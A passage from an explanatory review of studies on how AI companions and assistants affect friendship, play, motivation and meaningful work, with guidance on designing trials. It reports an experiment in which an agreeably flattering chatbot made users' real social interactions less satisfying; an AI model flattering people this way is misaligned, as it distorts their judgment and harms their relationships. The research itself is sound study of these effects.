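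The other trial is the experiment on flattering chatbots described earlier, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). It assigned 1,364 people in the United States to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times over three weeks. Satisfaction with real-world social interaction averaged 5.51 out of 7 among people given the agreeable chatbot and 5.70 among those given the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

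Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Those who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the agreeable chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. The student might go to the chess club as often as before but find it a little more disappointing.

Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary conversations. The results support making companions less agreeable. But the trial's main comparisons don't show whether a neutral companion is better for someone's friendships than no companion, even though the trial included people who used no chatbot.

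### Two weeks without an assistant

AI assistants may affect friendship even when people use them for work. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked the most popular services. About 84 per cent of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

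Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person (0.18) and felt more social support (0.10). Mood and general well-being did not clearly change. Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among those who answered a follow-up survey.

Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally get from the AI, such as recipes. Only 7.7 per cent of the fourteen-day group's comments mentioned this, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, it complicates the idea that an assistant supports friendship by saving people time. If the student saves ten minutes by asking an assistant about a difficult chord, she has one less reason to ring her bandmate.

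The effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in. People who had given up AI for two weeks may have expected to become more sociable, or made an effort to be. Also, 86 per cent of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, who stood to earn much less. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this difference statistically, but the correction is valid only if the information they had collected accounts for who left. If the one-day participants who left were less lonely than those who stayed, giving up AI would look more helpful than it was.

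### Lonely people choose companions

Surveys, unlike any trial so far, reach people who have used companions for months or years. But people with few friends have more reason to try a companion, so users can be lonelier than non-users even if the companion has no effect on loneliness.

Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that half of them use an AI companion, compared with a tenth of everyone else. The town then has 180 users, of whom 100 (56 per cent) are lonely, and 820 non-users, of whom 100 (12 per cent) are lonely. Now suppose a fifth of the lonely users stop being lonely because of the companion. A survey would still find that 44 per cent of users are lonely, compared with 12 per cent of non-users, so the companion would look harmful even though it had helped.

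Interviews suggest that this kind of selection happens. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 Replika users named gaps in their relationships that the AI companion could fill. One was a 40-year-old woman whose disability makes it hard for her to leave home and who had become withdrawn and anxious.

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and that these people were lonelier than the rest. Gallup says it can't tell whether loneliness led them to AI or AI affected their social lives. Using AI for companionship was also more common among people with online-only friends. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so many of those who used AI as a companion must also have had such a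 friendship.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. More intense use seemed at first to go with higher well-being, but among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, it went with lower well-being, especially if they had come mainly for companionship. Users who told the chatbot more sensitive things about themselves also tended to have lower well-being. Nature Human Behaviour has since published the study, and Stanford HAI summarises the results in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

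Only about 12 per cent of these users said companionship was their main reason for using Character.AI, but just over half described the chatbot as something like a friend, companion or partner. A survey that identifies companion users by their stated motive would therefore miss most of the people who have formed a bond.

A Japanese survey of 14,721 adults in January 2025 found the opposite association. Raymond (2026) reports in *AIコンパニオン利用者は幸福感が高い傾向 孤独な人ほど効果大か* that people who used AI for conversation or emotional support had slightly higher life satisfaction, happiness and sense of purpose than people who didn't. People who used AI only for tasks such as searching did not clearly differ from non-users. The link with companion use was stronger among lonelier people. It was also stronger among people with a moderate number of friends than among those with very few or very many.

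These results conflict less than they seem to. The Japanese survey compared companion users with everyone else, while the Stanford researchers compared heavier and lighter users of one product. So companion users could be happier than average even if the most isolated and intense of them were the unhappiest. The Japanese researchers also had few companion users in their sample, and they warn that happier people may be more likely to try a companion.

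### Following people for a year

Repeated surveys can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company, which is what selection predicts. In the other direction, an increase in chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not significantly predict a lower score on a broader and more stable measure of social connection.

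In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn takes this to mean that lonely people may turn to AI, which may then make them lonelier. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but loneliness that follows AI use can have another cause. A student who is about to break up with her boyfriend might start talking to an AI companion in March and feel isolated by June because of the break-up.

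In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensely at first tended to still be doing so. At the second survey, those who were more involved with the chatbots spent less time with people in person (standardised coefficients between −0.14 and −0.17), and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower well-being.

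The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company, but they measured time with people and current chatbot use in the same survey, so the data can't show which changed first. After adjustment for current use and earlier well-being, chatbot use a year earlier did not directly predict current well-being. The results are equally consistent with displacement and with people spending more time on Character.AI because they had fewer people to see.

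### Mood, loneliness and friendships

A companion can cheer the student up tonight, leave her as lonely in a month as she is now, and make no difference to how many friends she has in a year. In the UBC trial, a companion improved people's mood but did not make them less lonely over time. Loneliness and social contact also don't always change along with general well-being, and they didn't when people gave up ChatGPT. People who used the agreeable chatbot saw their friends just as much but enjoyed it less.

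Results also depend on what a study compares the companion with. Talking to a companion may be better than spending an evening watching videos and worse than texting a classmate. Which result matters to someone deciding how to spend her evening depends on whether she has a classmate to text.

De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion reduced loneliness over a week, while the UBC researchers found no such benefit after two weeks. The results may differ because people answer differently when asked how lonely they feel around the time of a chat than when asked about their lives in general. The relief may also wear off, as the appeal of the warmer chatbots did. No trial has tested these explanations against each other.

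Very few of the studies measured friendship itself.

| Study | Design | What it measured about people's social lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Experiments, up to a week | Loneliness |
| UBC | Trial, two weeks | Loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Trial, three weeks | Loneliness, social health and effects on relationships, as users saw them |
| Fang and colleagues | Trial, four weeks | Loneliness and amount of contact |
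| Kirk and colleagues | Trial, four weeks | Loneliness and social ties, combined in one score |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Trial, three weeks | Satisfaction with social interaction, feeling understood and time with others |
| Zhao and colleagues | Trial, two weeks | Loneliness, support and number of people seen |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two surveys, a year apart | Time with people in person |
| Gallup's survey | One survey | Loneliness and quality of friendships, as respondents rated it |

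Gallup came closest to measuring friendship because it asked about the quality of people's friendships, but it asked only once. The closest measures in the trials were questions about social ties, such as how many friends someone could call on for help. The answers are unlikely to change much in a few weeks, since people seldom make or lose a close friend that quickly. None of the studies asked the friends, so if friendship requires each person to care about the other, the studies measured only one side of it.

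### Companions that encourage human contact

The trials of warmth and agreement each randomised a feature that a designer could leave out. Apparently nobody has published a trial of adding encouragement to see other people, which would compare a companion that has this feature with an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) suggests that a companion should act as a temporary bridge to other people. It would remind the user of her past social successes, encourage her to get back in touch with someone, and then prompt her to take a specific step, such as sending a message. The proposal responds to a real problem, since a user who leaves one companion may simply move to another. But if her contacts don't reply, the prompts could keep reminding her of the friendships she lacks.

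*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, recommends that future studies test the same companion with and without a set of protective features. These include firm limits on the roles it plays and farewells that don't pressure the user to stay.

The MIT and OpenAI trial provides weak, incidental evidence on whether a chatbot's encouragement leads people to see more of others. Automatic classifiers found that the text chatbot reminded people of the value of human connection in about 23 per cent of its messages and suggested social activities in about 15 per cent, more often than either voice version did. Yet people who used text showed no sign of seeing more of others, and they were slightly lonelier after adjustment for time spent. Text and voice differ in many other ways, so the encouragement might have helped while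 something else cancelled out the benefit. General advice to seek company is also easy to ignore, and a specific suggestion might work better, such as telling the student that the chess club meets on Thursday, two stops away.

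## Play and meaningful activity: what experiments have found

Play is easier than friendship to study in a laboratory because a game can start and finish within an hour. In *What Can I Do for You* (Zhang, Zhao and Simeone, 2026), 24 people played a virtual-reality puzzle four times, each time with a different kind of help from an AI companion. Players opened a door by pushing five coloured stones onto circles of matching colours. The companion was a character in the scene that could talk and push stones, and it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

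### Help that takes over the game

In one mode, players had no help. In another, they worked out the solution themselves and could tell the companion which stones to push. In the discussion mode, the companion proposed a plan and, once the player agreed, carried it out with them. In the last mode, the companion solved the whole puzzle while the player watched.

Zhang and colleagues varied the order of the modes. After each mode, participants rated its workload and answered eleven questions about qualities of the experience such as challenge, mastery, meaning and enjoyment.

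| Mode | Workload (0 to 20) | Experience (higher is better) | Players who liked it best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 7.23 | 5.47 | 3 |
| Companion follows commands | 5.59 | 6.16 | 10 |
| Companion discusses a plan | 5.06 | 5.89 | 11 |
| Companion plays alone | 3.69 | 2.61 | 0 |

When the companion played alone, players' workload was about half what it was without help, but their ratings of challenge, mastery, meaning and enjoyment fell sharply. Low scores for challenge and mastery were almost inevitable because players weren't solving the puzzle themselves. The fall in enjoyment is more informative, because people often like watching others play. One participant said, "I don't know what I should do in this mode." Players also couldn't talk to the companion in this mode, which may have lowered their ratings too.

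The other two kinds of help didn't spoil the experience. Players rated the command mode clearly higher than playing without help. They also rated the discussion mode higher, but that smaller difference might be chance, and so might the difference between these two modes. In both, the companion did some of the pushing, but players still had decisions to make.

Games can also contain chores. One participant wanted to hand over the daily tasks in the game *Genshin Impact*, which were so repetitive that they "drained my enthusiasm". An assistant that did those tasks might leave more time for the parts the player enjoys.

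The study can't show how much help is best, because the modes also differed in who took the initiative and how much the player talked. Some participants found the puzzle too easy to need discussing, and replies in the discussion mode took three to five seconds. The command mode may owe some of its high score to the novelty of a talking character, which players didn't have when they played without help. Zhang and colleagues point out that a scripted companion could have carried out the same commands, so the result isn't specific to language models. Each person played only one short session.

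### Skill at logic puzzles

Help can reduce how much a player learns from a game, even if she enjoys it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 124 adults in the United States. Each puzzle gave five clues to the correct order of six objects. Participants solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again.

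The help was a button that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Participants earned a point for each puzzle they solved. Each time they used the button, some lost 0.1 points and others lost 0.18. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was always right, which makes it more like a hint button than an assistant that explains things.

| | No help available | Expensive help | Cheap help |
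| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement, in correctly placed objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Average seconds per puzzle in the final phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

All three groups got better at the puzzles. The group with cheap help improved less than the group without help, but the evidence for this is weak (one-sided p < 0.10). In the final phase, the groups were about equally accurate. The clearest difference was in speed, with the cheap-help group taking about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the no-help group.

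How often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before first asking for help improved slightly more. This fits the idea that someone who tries first and then takes a hint can still learn. But participants chose when to ask, and those keener to learn may have waited longer. Of the 82 people who could buy hints, 33 never did.

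These results concern skill, which matters more in some kinds of play than in others. If the student stops improving at chess, her regular opponent may start beating her every week, but someone who solves a logic puzzle over breakfast may not mind taking another 20 seconds. The participants also earned money for each puzzle they solved, so they may have treated the task more like work than a hobby.

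### Human and computer opponents

An assistant can play chess against the student or find her a human opponent. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that compared human and computer opponents, and combined nine of them in a meta-analysis. Across 25 measurements, players responded more strongly to human opponents, by 0.63 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94).

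That figure combines motivation, how pleasant the game felt and how excited players were, which researchers sometimes measured by heart rate or facial muscle activity. Motivation is probably closer to enjoyment than a racing heart is, because psychologists often treat enjoyment of a game as a form of motivation. For motivation alone, the advantage of human opponents was 0.44 standard deviations. At that size, a person playing a human would be more motivated than a person playing a computer about 62 per cent of the time.

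The evidence is less consistent on whether people wanted to play again. Four of the 25 measurements recorded this, and only one clearly favoured human opponents. Two studies, published in 2006 and 2009, provided more than half of the 25 measurements and most of the largest differences.

In six of the nine studies, the researchers misled participants about their opponent. In five of those six, a computer controlled the opponent even when participants believed they were playing a person. Part of the advantage therefore seems to come from believing that the opponent is human. This gives an assistant a reason to look for a human opponent before offering to play. But none of the studies compared playing a computer with not playing at all, which may be the student's only alternative late at night. Most of the studies described the opponent only as a "computer", and people might respond differently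 to a modern AI system that talks about the game.

Neither enjoyment nor skill shows whether someone was playing. A chess player who hates every minute of a lost game has still played it, because she chose to take on its obstacles. The virtual-reality study came closest to measuring this choice with its questions about challenge and autonomy, but a player can have plenty of both in a game she joined only because a researcher paid or asked her to.

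### A toy that could not pretend

Pretend play often has no fixed goal or rules, but the players have to go along with what the others imagine. Researchers at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from the company Curio that talks using generative AI. The study covered children aged three to five, according to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child 'Psychological Safety' Concerns*.

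The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a three-year-old who offered the AI toy Gabbo an imaginary present. Gabbo replied, "I can't open the present", and changed the subject. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) describes another child who told the toy that it was time to go to sleep, and it answered that it did not sleep. Both replies were accurate, but they got in the way of the game. An ordinary teddy bear would have stayed silent, so the children could have opened the present for it or decided that it was asleep.

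The toy was also bad at playing with several people. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's and ignored children who interrupted it. Its mistakes could also matter outside the game. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026) reports that when a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo heard "you're sad", assured him that it was a happy little bot and moved on.

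The researchers kept the study small so that they could observe play in detail. Their recordings are good evidence that a toy on sale can fail in these ways, but with 14 children and one toy, they can't show how common such failures are. They also can't show whether children who own talking toys pretend less at other times, or whether the toys harm their development. Answering those last two questions would require following children for much longer and comparing them with children who have ordinary toys. The Cambridge team found only seven earlier studies, all from before toys with large language models became common.

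Manufacturers could fix some of these faults by improving speech recognition and designing the toy to join in pretend play. But a child might prefer a toy that pretends well to a sibling who wants a turn at deciding what happens next. Jenny Gibson, who co-wrote the study, suggests that designers consider how a child and a parent or sibling would play with the toy together. Many parents and educators in the study thought AI toys could eventually help children learn to communicate, but the sessions did not test this.

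### Wanting to do it for its own sake

A hobby depends on intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) compares creative work done with and without AI. Intrinsic motivation averaged 4.08 with AI and 4.93 without it, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations. Feelings such as interest, determination and inspiration were also weaker with AI.

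Extrinsic motivation, which comes from rewards outside the activity, fell less than half as much as intrinsic motivation. The paper suggests that extrinsic motivation depends more on the finished work and intrinsic motivation more on the process of making it. If so, a songwriter who used AI might still want a finished song to perform but look forward less to writing it.

The effect might also carry over into later tasks. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) summarises a 2025 dataset from a different team, also led by someone named Wu, in which people performed better with generative AI but had less intrinsic motivation once they had to continue without it. One possible reason is that an ordinary task seems duller after an easy one.

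Programming students interviewed for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) describe a similar loss. One said that AI "takes away that feeling of, 'oh, I did this on my own.'" Another felt less accomplished after using AI but also expected to "probably fail" without it. These students can't know how they would have felt about the same course without AI.

Other studies find that AI increases motivation. In a survey reported in *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), about 65 per cent of humanities and social science students said AI made them more motivated to learn, and 13 per cent said it made them less so. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites experiments in which university students were more motivated with AI-assisted teaching than with conventional teaching. Contractor and Reyes name greater enjoyment of learning as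 one of two mechanisms behind the higher test scores in their experiment.

Both sets of results could be right, because the studies covered different activities. Someone stuck on music theory may become keener to learn when an AI tutor explains it, but lose interest in a song when the AI writes half of it. But the studies also used different methods, and students who already like AI may be more likely to say it motivated them. An experiment would have to give the same people both kinds of help to find out whether the kind of help explains the difference.

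### Which parts of a job feel meaningful

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI is likely to affect the parts of paid work that people find meaningful. They asked 202 workers in the United States to rate tasks they knew well, covering 171 tasks in total. Workers rated, for example, whether a task felt worthwhile, whether they were free to decide how to do it, and whether they did it only to satisfy bureaucracy. The researchers then used GPT-4o to simulate workers' ratings for 10,131 tasks.

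The researchers used a patent-based index to identify tasks that current or near-future AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up. These tasks included an art director's basic layouts and an actuary's probability tables for natural disasters, and they scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom than tasks less exposed to AI. The less exposed tasks, such as counselling a student through academic and personal problems, depended more on noticing emotions, meeting in person, building relationships and supporting social connection.

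This suggests that AI may affect some of the tasks people enjoy most, rather than just relieving them of dull ones. But the differences were often small, and the researchers counted gaps as small as 0.1 on a five-point scale. When they repeated the analysis using only the human ratings, they confirmed six of the seven differences, but not the one for creativity. The evidence that AI threatens creative tasks in particular therefore comes mainly from GPT-4o's ratings.

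The study also did not follow anyone whose job changed when AI arrived. An exposed task is one that AI could affect, so the art director might end up with less layout work, better layouts or more time to try unusual ones. Ranjit and colleagues fear "mass demoralization" if people lose the sense that the work is theirs, but their data only show where this might happen.

They recommend several ways for designers to protect the meaningful parts of work:

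- The worker writes down two or three main ideas before the AI drafts anything.
- The AI offers several alternatives, and the worker can accept or reject small pieces instead of replacing the whole text.
- The worker can mark a stage as one she wants to do herself, and the AI then gives only suggestions or feedback on it.
- In teaching, care and management, the AI prepares notes before a conversation but does not speak for the worker during it.

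The researchers also want workers to have a say in which tasks their employers automate, because managers and software suppliers usually decide this without them. An art director can't mark layouts as her own work if her manager has already automated them.

Ranjit and colleagues have not tested these recommendations. The first resembles the answer-first friction that Chen and Gero tested, which increased ownership but did not clearly improve recall. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work more meaningful when they took part in decisions alongside AI and remained accountable for the results. The virtual-reality players likewise preferred modes that left them something to decide.

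### People who could not take part before

For someone who can't play a game or take up a hobby without AI, the help should be compared with not doing the activity at all. An assistant that explains the rules, reads the board aloud or moves the pieces on request could give that person a chance to play, even if a more experienced player would find the same help a nuisance.

In the virtual-reality study, physical demand varied more between the modes than any other part of the workload, and in a pilot test the companion carried out 46 of 48 spoken commands correctly the first time. Voice commands might therefore make the game playable for people who can't comfortably make the hand gestures. But everyone in the main study had played video games before, and the researchers did not compare players who needed this help with players who didn't.

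Nine of the 24 participants cared mainly about completing tasks, and several had little interest in games. One said, "I rarely play games because I'm not good at it." Five of the nine preferred giving the companion commands, three preferred discussing a plan and one preferred playing without help. None chose to have the companion play alone. Even people who seldom play seem to want to take part in the game when they do, although nine people are too few to show how common this is.

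Zhang and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that chatbots can help players understand unfamiliar games. This help can remove obstacles that have little to do with the game itself, such as a confusing rulebook that makes someone give up on a board game before she reaches its challenge. An assistant can answer her questions about the rules during the first round and leave all the moves to her.

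Practicing with a machine can also make an activity less frightening. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early childhood development, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a social robot. She added that they still have to learn to read in front of people, so the robot is most useful if a child eventually feels ready to do that.

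## How a study could tell whether a design protects these goods

To find out whether children who practise reading to a robot go on to read to people, researchers would have to follow them for months and compare them with similar children who practised another way. Few studies of AI and personal goods have done anything like this, and most don't test whether a design protects those goods.

### What each kind of evidence can show

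The table starts with evidence about the assistant alone, moves on to associations in people's lives, and ends with causes.

| Kind of evidence | The question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Test of model behaviour | What does the assistant do when it gets a certain message? |
| Survey at one time | Who uses AI, and how are they doing? |
| Diary or repeated survey | Which changes first, a person's use of AI or her social life? |
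| Randomised use | What happens to people when researchers give them an AI system? |
| Paid withdrawal | What happens to existing users when they stop? |
| Encouragement | What happens to people who use AI only because someone invited them to? |
| Staggered launch | What happens to a community when a product arrives? |
| Outage or ban | What do people do just after they lose access? |
| One feature changed | What does that feature do to the people who use the assistant? |

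*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most relevant test of model behaviour. It tests 25 models on six behaviours that might support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape her future willfully through her actions. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500. Another model marked each reply out of 10, taking off points for listed faults.

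| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for something but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph containing one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
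| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Three Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent on social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent. A developer could use such a test to notice when a new model has lost a behaviour the old one had. The scores are out of date, since the newest models tested came out in 2025.

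The marking seems reasonably reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the marking model's agreement with the average of 468 human raters was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for individual raters' agreement with the average of the others. But a good mark doesn't mean that users learned anything or kept their friendships. In the learning tests, the user has already asked not to be told the answer, so a model can score well just by following instructions. Each test is also a single message, whereas a companion's influence builds up over months. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of the behaviours they measure.

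A survey taken at one time can't separate the effects of AI companions from the reasons lonely people choose them. Following people over time helps, provided they stay in the study. In the survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, only 37 per cent answered again a year later. If people who had made friends were less likely to reply, the survey would have undercounted good outcomes. In the same analysis, time with people accounted for only a small part of the link between heavy chatbot use and lower well-being (−0.02, compared with −0.11 for the rest), which weakens the explanation that chatbots lower well-being by displacing time with people.

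Randomly assigning who uses a design helps separate its effects from existing differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't, and from changes that would have happened anyway. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long trial of a well-being tool for students in which loneliness fell in both groups as the students settled in. It fell slightly faster among those with the tool, with a standardised effect of −0.03. Without a control group, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of the tool.

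In a paid withdrawal study, researchers pay people who already use a product to stop using it for a time. The model is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their well-being rose, they knew less about the news, and they used Facebook less afterwards. Earlier randomised studies of Facebook were much smaller and shorter. In one listed in the paper, 84 women browsed either Facebook or information about ocelots for 20 minutes.

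Zhao and colleagues used the same method for AI assistants and recruited only people who would give them up for $40 a week. This excluded anyone too attached to an assistant to accept that price, and a designer may most want to know about those people.

When researchers can't make people use or give up a product, they can invite a random half to use it and compare everyone they invited with everyone they didn't. If the invitation affects people only through their use of the product, dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in use gives the product's effect on people who used it because they were invited. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar study, in which randomly chosen customer service staff at Alibaba received access to an AI assistant. Other effects of the invitation are harder to rule out in a study of friendship, because an email inviting a student to try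 an assistant that helps people find friends might itself prompt her to call someone.

A staggered launch can reveal effects on people who never use the product. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared US colleges as Facebook reached them at different times and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. If half the students at a college have AI companions, college life may likewise change for the other half.

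A launch study's findings also depend on what someone recorded. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, could measure how many issues 5,172 customer support workers resolved per hour because the company tracked this, but no company counts its users' friendships. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared three countries that received an AI writing tool with Australia, the control. The wording of petitions changed, but their success did not.

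Outages and bans are sudden, so people have little time to prepare, but some find ways around them. *Beyond Code* (2025), which examines software developers during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, points out that people who kept using it through a virtual private network would make the ban's effect look smaller than it was. Losing an AI companion can also affect people in itself. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study of 58 users of the companion app Soulmate, some of whom experienced its closure as the loss of a relationship. Measuring how they were that week would reveal little about how they would have been if they had never had a companion.

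### Why giving people AI does not test a design

Suppose an assistant tells students about clubs, which improves their friendships by 0.1 standard deviations, and also flatters them, which worsens their friendships by the same amount. A trial that gave the assistant to half the students would find no effect. From that result, the assistant's designer would have no reason to keep the information about clubs or remove the flattery.

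To test a design principle, researchers need to give everyone the same assistant and randomly vary one feature. Kirk and colleagues came closest to this with their five levels of warmth. Before the main trial, they checked with 297 people that the change altered the model's relationship-seeking behavior and did little damage to its coherence. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, so a trial of only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed the peak.

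The trial would have to last much longer than the four weeks of Zhao and colleagues' study. Even feelings can take time to change. After two weeks without AI, their participants' sense of competence and autonomy had not clearly improved, but a difference appeared two weeks later. For friendship, six months is a more sensible minimum.

Even a long trial needs a comparison group. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice for five days from a chatbot that either did or did not use personal information about them. Changes in how close and useful the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. Someone who had followed only the personalised group could have wrongly attributed those changes to personalisation.

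### How many people a study needs

For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 180 people per group, an effect of 0.2 takes 400, and an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600.

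Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect of at least 0.3 and found one of about 0.1. Their study was more sensitive than the formula implies because it measured people repeatedly, but a larger study could easily produce a different estimate. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group, about twice what the formula gives for an effect of 0.3, because they wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size and allowed for testing many outcomes.

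A study needs many more people when the treatment doesn't reach everyone. If an invitation changes the behaviour of only a fifth of people, an effect of 0.2 on them becomes an average difference of 0.04 between the groups. The study then needs 16/0.04², or 10,000 people per group, which is 25 times as many as if the invitation changed everyone's behaviour. Even when an assistant is built into the task, some people don't use it. In an experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 84 per cent of the people offered an AI assistant used it, and an estimated 13 per cent of the control group used AI against instructions. The difference in use between the groups was therefore about 70 percentage points, which roughly doubles the number of people needed.

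### Measuring friendship, play and meaning

A study of friendship should question the friends as well as the student. Researchers could ask her whom she counts as a friend and then, with her permission, ask those people the same question. A friendship would count as mutual if each person named the other. Some friends won't answer, and those who do are probably the closer ones. This distorts a comparison between groups less if friends in every group answer at similar rates.

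Researchers could also count the calls, visits and messages she starts, leaving out messages the assistant wrote. Records are better than memory for this. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had given up AI for longer said they were using it less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records some of them shared showed no clear difference. A count still needs interpreting, because someone whose friends have stopped replying may start more conversations.

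Other behaviour can be ambiguous too. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment by whether participants chose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44 per cent did. But people also said goodbye unusually often to the coldest version, and about one in six of those who did felt worse afterwards. They may have had some motive other than fondness.

Loneliness questionnaires measure a feeling, which can improve because a person has made friends or because she has stopped hoping to. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared a companion with word games, reports that companion users wanted social connection more after one and two weeks. That could reflect a healthy desire for company or a need that the chatbot failed to meet. A study should also measure satisfaction and contact separately, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that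 flattery reduced satisfaction without changing contact.

For play, a good measure is whether people return to an activity when no AI is available. Researchers could switch the assistant off for two weeks and see whether a student still plays chess. If she doesn't, she may have lost interest or taken up climbing, so they should count anything she does for its own sake. Questionnaires on intrinsic motivation cover interest and enjoyment, but people who answer just after a bad game may underrate a hobby they love.

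A deeper problem with questionnaires on meaning is that Sisyphus would get the highest score after his injection, although on Wolf's view his life has not become meaningful. Answers may also depend on the person's mood that day. Researchers could ask the student at the start which project she would be sorry to give up, then find out six months later whether she is still working on it and which parts she did herself.

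### Friends who are not in the study

If the assistant helps the student make friends, some of them may be in the control group. They gain a friend too, so the difference between the groups shrinks even though the design works. The difference can also overstate the benefit. If a chess club has ten places and the assistant's users take all ten, they gain at the expense of others who wanted to join. The student might also drop an old friend to make time for a new one.

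Assigning each hall of residence to one version reduces the mixing, but the study then needs more participants because students in the same hall tend to have similar social lives. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of participants per hall and ρ is the share of the variation between halls. With 20 participants per hall and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.38. Researchers can also survey students in each hall who don't use the assistant, to see whether their friendships change.

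### When a study finds no difference

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that two designs are equally good. The word-game trial found no significant effect on loneliness. But with only 183 participants, a simple comparison has a margin of error of almost 0.3 standard deviations either way, so the trial could have missed a useful benefit or a worrying harm.

Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether the difference between designs is too small to matter. Before the study, they set a limit, which is the smallest difference they would care about. They conclude that the designs are equivalent only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction. Kirk and colleagues' 95 per cent interval for social health, from −0.02 to 0.10, would meet a limit of 0.2 but not one of 0.05. Assuming there is no real difference,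 the number of people needed in each group is about 17 divided by the square of the limit, or about 1,700 for a limit of 0.1.

### Keeping the measures out of training

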